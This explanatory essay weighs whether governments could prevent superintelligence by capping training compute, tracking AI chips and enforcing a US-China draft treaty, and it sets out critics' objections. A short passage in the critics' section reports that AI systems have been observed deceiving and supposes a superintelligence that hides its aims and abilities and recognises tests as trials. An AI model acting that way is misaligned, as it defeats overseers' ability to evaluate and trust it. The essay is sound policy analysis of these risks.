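# Can governments prevent superintelligence by controlling where AI computing power is located?

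## Why AI computing power has a location, and what a ban would restrict

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Developers produce the most capable systems by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips sit in buildings, draw electricity from a grid and fall under the law of the country they are in. Some researchers therefore propose that governments ban the largest of these computations to prevent or delay superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

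If one or more governments banned the development of superintelligence, could they enforce the ban, and would it matter where the chips are? Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 supporting a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe to build and the public supports building it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, and they have drafted a treaty to stop it from being built.

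### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In a training run, chips set the weights by processing a large amount of data, measuring the model's errors and adjusting the weights slightly, many times over. Inference is running the model after training, for instance to answer a user. The finished weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips in another country, using far fewer chips than training required. A ban on training therefore has to take effect before the run is complete.

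A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it more fully as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers approximate real numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The two measures are easy to confuse, and legal texts use both.

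An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. In training, each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips must exchange the corrections they have calculated before the next step can begin. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers have had a strong reason to keep each cluster in one building. Inference on text needs much less traffic, since only words go in and out. The difference is large enough that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the data connection between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users but could not efficiently join a larger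 training run.

### Why regulators look at compute

A government could also try to regulate the data, algorithms or skilled people that go into an AI model. The case for regulating compute instead rests on four of its properties, which *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out. This 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, is about how one party could check what another is doing with AI.

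Compute is necessary for developing advanced AI. By the Board's figures, the amount used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. Compute is also detectable, because large-scale development fills large buildings and uses a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can withhold chips from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and nobody can control the copies. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the connections between them. The Board adds that the supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

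The case for controlling computing power depends mostly on AI development needing large amounts of it. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a hundredth of the computation, a regulator could still count that computation, but would have to find much smaller amounts of it. Today's large data centres are easy to find partly because their owners have no reason to hide them, so experience with them is a poor guide to how easily inspectors would find illegal sites. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres as long as such runs are legal, but expect violators of a ban to work covertly, perhaps by spreading a run over many sites.

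Counting every chip in a building would establish their total capacity, but not whether they were training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat finding the chips and checking their use as separate problems, and they consider checking their use difficult.

### What a rule can attach to

A law controlling where AI computing power is located can regulate the site, the chip, the training run, the company and its staff or, for computers in space, the launch.

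Sites are the most familiar case. A data centre needs land, permits and a power connection, and an official can walk into it. Leicht's *Escape Velocity*, an August 2026 essay on AI policy and space, calls data centres "a rare anchor" for public policy because the building stays even if a software company moves its business abroad. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid checks based on where hardware is or where it was shipped by renting data centre capacity in other jurisdictions.

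Rules can apply to a chip wherever it goes. A government might require owners to register each chip, or manufacturers to build in a way for it to report its location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They give four reasons: many data centres may come to operate as one, covert sites may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity that a regulator cares about, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

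A ban would forbid the training run, which is also the hardest thing to observe because its only outward sign is chips drawing power. To enforce a training cap (a legal limit on the total FLOP that may go into one model), a regulator needs trustworthy records of what the chips did, or inspectors with access to the chips.

Courts can reach companies and their staff even when they can't reach the hardware. For example, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the current laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is. Scher and colleagues would also restrict certain kinds of research, because better methods could make a cap on computation useless.

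Launches matter only if AI chips go into orbit in large numbers. Leicht argues that power over AI would then shift from the many local authorities that can now obstruct a data centre to whoever controls a few launch sites and to the federal agencies that license spaceflight and satellite communications. The companies would still be subject to American law, but officials could not physically enter the orbiting data centres.

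What a ban covers depends on whether it applies to data centres, chips or companies. Suppose a Californian company rents 30,000 chips in a permissive country, one that hosts compute without applying the restrictions others have adopted. A rule about data centres on American soil would not cover this arrangement, because the chips are abroad. A rule about chips would, provided that the exporting country kept track of them and can act on what it learns. A rule about the company depends much less on where the chips are, and would apply unless the company also moved its headquarters and people.

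### Thresholds already in law

Several governments have written training compute into law. The table gives the main cases.

| Measure | Training compute above | What follows | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public reports on the model and reports of serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
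| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | Duties to identify, assess and reduce risks | In force, with most fines deferred |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

None of these thresholds is a ban. A developer that crosses one takes on duties but may continue training. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, crossing the European threshold creates a presumption about the model, not a final verdict, and the European Commission can amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. South Korea's threshold is one of several criteria, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

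*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is further training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The law's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a Carnegie Endowment group (2026), describes a division of labour in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

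The American order of 2023 is the only measure in the table with a rule about place. It required reports on large training runs, and it also required anyone with a sufficiently large cluster to report "the existence and location of these clusters" (Federal Register, 2023). The initial threshold for reporting a cluster was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

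### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

A number such as 10^26 means little until it becomes a quantity of hardware. The conversion takes one line:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

We assume that an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, meaning it achieves 40% of that speed in practice because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so one chip contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

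A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days and about 40 megawatts, as much electricity as some 30,000 American homes use on average. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, and at that rate the chips alone would cost around $900 million. Yet the cluster is less than a third of the size that the 2023 order made reportable, so the rule about location would not have covered the site. The government would have learned of the run only through the separate duty to report training.

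Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 290 chips for 100 days. The hardware is worth about $9 million and draws 0.4 megawatts. With eight chips per server, it amounts to fewer than forty servers, which would fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. Models that they described in late 2025 as near the frontier were not far above this level. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

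The draft would allow at most sixteen chips together outside monitored facilities, and sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is a comfortable margin for one isolated group, but eighteen such groups working together without any loss of efficiency would need only about 100 days. Real groups in separate places would lose some efficiency to slow connections, and a good part of the dispute depends on the technical question of how much.

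A violator could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a year, a 10^26-operation run would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts instead of 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. The estimates also depend on the chip and the precision of its arithmetic. A newer chip may do the work of several H100s, which is why proposals count in H100-equivalents, and lower-precision arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's speed. These factors change the estimates by small multiples, while a cap of 10^26 operations is a hundred times higher than a cap of 10^24. The level of the cap therefore matters more than any of them in determining whether inspectors must look for something like a factory or a server room.

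### Three views

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary by capping training runs and accounting for chips. Opponents expect a ban to fail because algorithms will improve and some developers will hide or move. Or they expect it to do more harm than good, because it would forgo benefits and give governments surveillance powers. Others would rely less on a worldwide ban on large training sites and more on controlling chips, launches and companies, or on deterrence, in which each state avoids reckless projects because rivals could attack its computers.

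## The case that a treaty could hold

Supporters of a ban want to control chips as a way to reduce the danger from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence keep to human aims, and say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. Regulators of nuclear plants and other industries reject risks hundreds of times smaller. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues would stop well short of the point where one might.

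By their estimates, if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A halt that lasts for decades therefore has to cover everyone.

Rivals might keep such a treaty because superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, but Scher points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that cheated successfully would therefore gain nothing. This argument applies only to governments that believe they couldn't control a superintelligence. One that expected to control its own would have a strong reason to cheat, and most of the draft's articles are meant to catch or stop such a government.

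### A coalition led by two countries

The November 2025 draft has fifteen articles. Under Article I, each member promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from building it "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft, any unauthorised training above its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

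Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to do the daily work. The Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep the register of chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

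Scher and colleagues want a small council because AI changes quickly and each additional member would slow its decisions. They expect most other countries to follow the two leading AI powers, which could offer them security and access to computing, or impose sanctions on them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

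The small Council also creates a problem, because either of its two members could block an inspection of its own territory. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the consent of the whole Council. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification efforts through their intelligence services. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both countries.

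### Limits on training

Article IV divides training runs by size. The table also shows how long sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored site, would take to reach each limit. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 10^24 FLOP because they assume low-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation; more cautious assumptions give about five.

| Training run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach the limit |
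|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, approval and monitoring | Two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | – |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | About ten weeks |

The drafters would prefer to limit models' abilities directly. But developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late, so the treaty limits the computation used in training instead. The drafters chose a limit of 10^24 operations because they expect models trained with that much computation to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some room for methods to improve. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens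 of large warships.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Officials would also learn from these runs how capable a model of a given size has become. Without them, the Technical Body would have little basis for deciding when to lower the limits.

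The draft limits further training separately because some models have already been built. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those files, but they can try to stop people from making the models much more capable. The limit looks weak on the draft's own figures, because someone with sixteen undeclared chips and a downloaded model could reach 10^23 FLOP, the maximum allowed, in about ten weeks without owning a cluster that the law requires them to register.

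The Technical Body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. People could also keep using today's models.

### Finding the chips and gathering them

A limit on training is of little use if inspectors don't know where the chips are. Article V therefore covers every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s that share a building, have fast connections or work together on a task. Each member would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed, since someone might repair it.

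Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues plan to monitor the largest clusters first, covering those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. To find them, authorities would use sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, satellite images and informers. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Under their schedule, the search for the smallest clusters would last into the second year, well past the deadline in Article V.

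The drafters argue that old chips matter even though factories will soon produce far more new ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the world's total. A hidden stock large enough for a dangerous run would be just as dangerous if the declared stock grew tenfold. They also reject a voluntary register, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

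Some treaty proponents want chips gathered into known sites because inspectors cannot yet monitor them reliably from a distance. Secure on-chip mechanisms for remote monitoring might take two to five years to build. Gathering the chips also makes them easier to switch off or destroy if a government breaks the agreement, which should discourage violations.

Article VI would place monitors in chip factories and track each new chip until it reaches a declared site. Scher speculates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, which is the draft's best reason to think the job is manageable. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, so a country that wanted its own AI data centres would have a reason to join. Sales of chip-making machines would face stricter review, even between members, because a country that acquired a factory and then left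 the treaty could supply itself for much longer than the few years that chips last.

Under Article VII, inspectors would continuously check that the declared chips were not training forbidden models, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

The draft could have gone further and required governments to destroy the chips. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, giving others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this because people benefit from existing AI and because they think monitoring can work. They accept that a country breaking the agreement could therefore move much faster.

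### Limits on research

Article VIII, the part the drafters least like defending, would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

Without this article, the limits on training would eventually stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen unregistered chips could then produce it in a week. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and the drafters consider wrong. A sudden discovery that reduced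 the computation needed would be worse, because governments might have no warning.

Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, before it reached the Supreme Court. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The draft treaty would also offer money, alongside penalties.

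To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, which is few enough people to monitor. But a small team looking for a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and Scher described verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

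### Cheats, outsiders and members that leave

Suppose American intelligence suspects a hidden data centre in another member country. Under Article XI, that country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but software can spread widely in that time. If the Council is not satisfied with the answer, it can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Article X also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because staff may be outsiders' only source of information about a project inside a military base.

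A country that refuses to join or openly breaks the rules would face sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those fail, Article XII permits what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must do only what is necessary, limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

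Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state them because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will provoke an attack, and because written conditions may prevent misuse. As precedents they cite Stuxnet, the computer attack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states will use force against a technology they fear, but not that force works. The drafters say that precedent proves only that a measure is possible.

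The legal basis is also uncertain. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which covers responses to an armed attack, and extends it to action before any attack. Members could agree to that extension among themselves, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not be bound by it and might respond to a strike on its data centres as it would to any other act of war.

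The agreement has no end date. The Council could amend it by consensus and would hold a review conference every three years. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving the problem of control. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. Otherwise a country could build up its industry under the treaty's protection and then leave. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and the drafters acknowledge that a determined government might do something similar. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the text.

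### Data centres at sea and in orbit

The draft has no clause on space, and its provisions assume that clusters are in buildings on land. But Article V applies to clusters within a member's jurisdiction, and a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers and the ships that fly its flag. Article V would therefore seem to cover a large group of chips on an American satellite.

Article V requires that inspectors have physical access, and gives as an example a site within twelve hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. The owner of an orbital data centre could hardly comply. Read strictly, the article would therefore rule out any orbital data centre with more than sixteen H100-equivalents, although nothing in the text suggests that Scher and colleagues intended this.

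The inspection rules fit even less well. Article X places the duty to admit inspectors on "the nation in which the site is present", but satellites and ships on the high seas are not in any nation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as their model, also covers places under a member's "jurisdiction or control", and copying that phrase would close part of the gap. Article XII calls superintelligence a threat if developed "anywhere on earth" but sets no geographical limit on the actions it permits, so members might read it as allowing an attack on a satellite.

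The drafters cite the Outer Space Treaty only as a model for amendment and withdrawal. They also cite the 1963 ban on nuclear tests, whose full title mentions outer space, so an arms treaty that explicitly covers space would have a precedent.

### Earlier drafts

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is older than the agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium above that level and regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards. Even then the cap was below the frontier. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, according to the *Summary* of the agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026. Members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less computation over time. They would also have reported large concentrations of chips, but the draft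 left the enforcement agency to later negotiations.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came with a much fuller text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft has the same limits on training and the same sixteen-chip rule as the November agreement, and many of its articles are nearly identical. The main difference is who makes the decisions. An International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the treaty under a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority could approve an inspection, so no single government could block one, but an amendment would fail if any member objected.

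The November draft drops majority voting on inspections so that the two countries that matter most can decide more quickly. It also narrows the limits on research to work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The book's treaty would restrict any improvement in the methods behind leading models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

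### What the drafters concede

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". If methods have kept improving at the rate they assume, a training run at their cap of 10^24 FLOP could achieve a year later what took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP then. That is about how much compute was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they described as near the state of the art in August 2025. They did not consider that model dangerous, but after a year's delay, a run within the cap could match it.

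The drafters worry more about models that can do AI research themselves. The draft mainly controls training and lets people run existing models freely, which is reasonable only if running those models cannot bring superintelligence much closer. The drafters thought this was still true in August 2025. Once it stops being true, inspectors would have to find out what the models are working on, which is far more intrusive and may not be possible. Delaying a treaty also gives governments time to build secret sites and lets more chips spread around the world.

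The drafters accept other drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and investors would lose money. The drafters also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. Multilateral oversight and narrow legal powers could limit abuse under the agreement. This argument is most persuasive to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is near would be weighing a definite increase in state power against a speculative increase in private power.

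The drafters acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not exist. MIRI responds that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or a surge of public support could create it. The United States and China could start with smaller steps, such as promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and later negotiate limits.

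### The campaign of 2026

During 2026 campaigners tried to create that support. ControlAI, an advocacy group that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, makes the case to the public in *Superintelligent AI*, which compares the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in June in the online magazine *Persuasion*, appeals to self-interest by arguing that no country benefits from an AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary that month for RUSI, a British defence research institute, similarly argued that the sensible response to a risk of extinction is to prevent the technology outright instead of trusting the industry to behave. The commentary came from one of the more than 800 prominent figures who had signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

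Some people who fear superintelligence want to slow its development rather than prohibit it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the forecasters behind the essay *AI 2027* had published a plan to spread that development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, argued that delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Scher and colleagues would agree that more time is valuable, but they think even a five-year pause might be too short.

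By September the idea had reached legislatures, with bills in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A week later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *Time*, urged governments to act before another "warning shot". World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, but said that practical solutions were needed.

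The drafters think a national law would not be enough, since a halt in the United States alone might gain only six months. A national law could still make a treaty easier to negotiate. Such a law would also have to define what it forbids, which has already caused trouble for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Reason*'s "Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI" (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. A limit set in FLOP avoids this problem because nobody has to judge how intelligent the resulting system is.

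## The case that a ban would fail or do more harm than good

Critics of a ban argue that governments could not enforce it. They also argue that governments should not try even if they could, because a successful ban would lead to deaths, require too much surveillance and give too few people too much power. Better inspection would weaken the first argument but might strengthen the second.

### Knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper

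The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and to stay under human control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and methods.
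2. Training a leading model is expensive, but a state or a rich company can easily afford it.
3. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost.
4. Enforcement would therefore need unprecedented international coordination, and harsher measures each time the cost fell.

One argument against a ban is that nonproliferation is infeasible. Nonproliferation would aim to keep superintelligence from most people and a worldwide ban would aim to keep it from everyone, but both would have to stop the same knowledge and hardware from spreading.

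Narayanan and Kapoor hold to this conclusion in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They add that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and rival states can match the leading models within months. Their 2025 essay classed hardware export controls as a form of nonproliferation. They now call US chip controls a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about, though still a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

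Miotti thinks chips are the bottleneck, because the chipmaker TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. But Miotti accepts much of the third premise, and warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

The gap of a few months is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers have caught up while free to train on large clusters, which a ban would take away. The outcome of a ban depends on how much computing power a dangerous model would need throughout the ban, and on whether limits on research could keep that amount from falling.

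### Cheating and the fear of cheating

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that one country outside a ban is enough to defeat it. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he says that China will not stop just because the United States does, so an American ban would give China the lead without removing the danger. He had already opposed a ban in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025).

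Some supporters of a worldwide ban also reject purely national measures. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, oppose a ban on new American data centres because developers could still build dangerous AI. They want to prohibit superintelligence itself. Castro's argument applies to a treaty only if one also assumes that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

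In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that an agreement could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Some governments would then start covert programmes, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Suspicion could be enough to cause this, because a government that believes its rival has a hidden cluster has a reason to build its own, which would confirm the rival's suspicions if discovered.

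The 2025 agreement is based on the expectation that cheating would gain nothing, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop as long as the other does. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the proposed coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

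Two heads of AI companies have described their own position similarly. A bill published by the office of Senator Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. But executives cannot commit their governments, and these two risked little by making such statements.

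The right description depends on whether governments believe they could control a superintelligence. If one government believes it could, the treaty will hold only if inspectors can find a covert project before it succeeds.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also think relying on a ban is dangerous because it might fail suddenly. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. They would put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Examples include using AI to test the computer security of hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic biology, and setting up early-warning systems.

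Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been far better at this than unaided people for years and is freely available, yet it became a standard tool for defenders. They admit that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites on the early internet, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish models, might make one harder to control. Resilience also depends on people surviving to repair the damage, and the ban's drafters expect that nobody would survive.

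Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on that danger because they expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They regard deception by AI systems, which researchers have already observed, as an engineering problem. Amodei has expressed similar confidence, and the mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that a superintelligence might hide both its aims and its abilities. Häggström points to growing evidence that present systems have some awareness of their situation. Trials on minor tasks would give little protection against a system that could recognise them as trials. The factual question is therefore whether testing can reveal the aims of an AI more capable than its testers.

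### Surveillance of general-purpose computers

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in July 2026 with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argues that no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI, or research towards it from other AI research. A satellite picture of a data centre also doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a model, mining bitcoin or running video calls. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and withdraw today's leading models.

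Counting AI chips and setting computing limits in FLOP would answer part of this objection, but inspectors would still have to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, which Scher acknowledges is difficult.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, as training became cheaper, a government enforcing a ban might have to restrict published weights, then approve each new model, then limit where researchers may travel. They recall that the American government once placed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor also object in principle to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

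Officials already have broad discretion to restrict access to AI models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026), Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States used export controls that June to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models, which in practice withdrew them from everyone. Froman calls Miotti's treaty "rather draconian", but the government acted without any treaty, and Froman blames such improvised measures on the lack of a clear law.

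*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds by noting that governments banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It argues that a ban today would barely affect ordinary people because leading AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. It accepts that a laptop might be enough in ten years, but proposes to prevent this by stopping research on chips and algorithms. The ban would thus spare ordinary computer users by placing much heavier restrictions on researchers.

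How intrusive a ban would be depends on how small a dangerous cluster could become and whether inspectors can check what chips are doing without seeing their owners' private data.

### Power over who may compute

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a different objection in a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an authorised group could build those parts. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world and might become a "global governmental cartel".

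Ball also expects any legal definition to cover useful systems, such as one that solves open problems in mathematics and speeds up science without threatening anyone. The summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* supports this, because it says the bill covers AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

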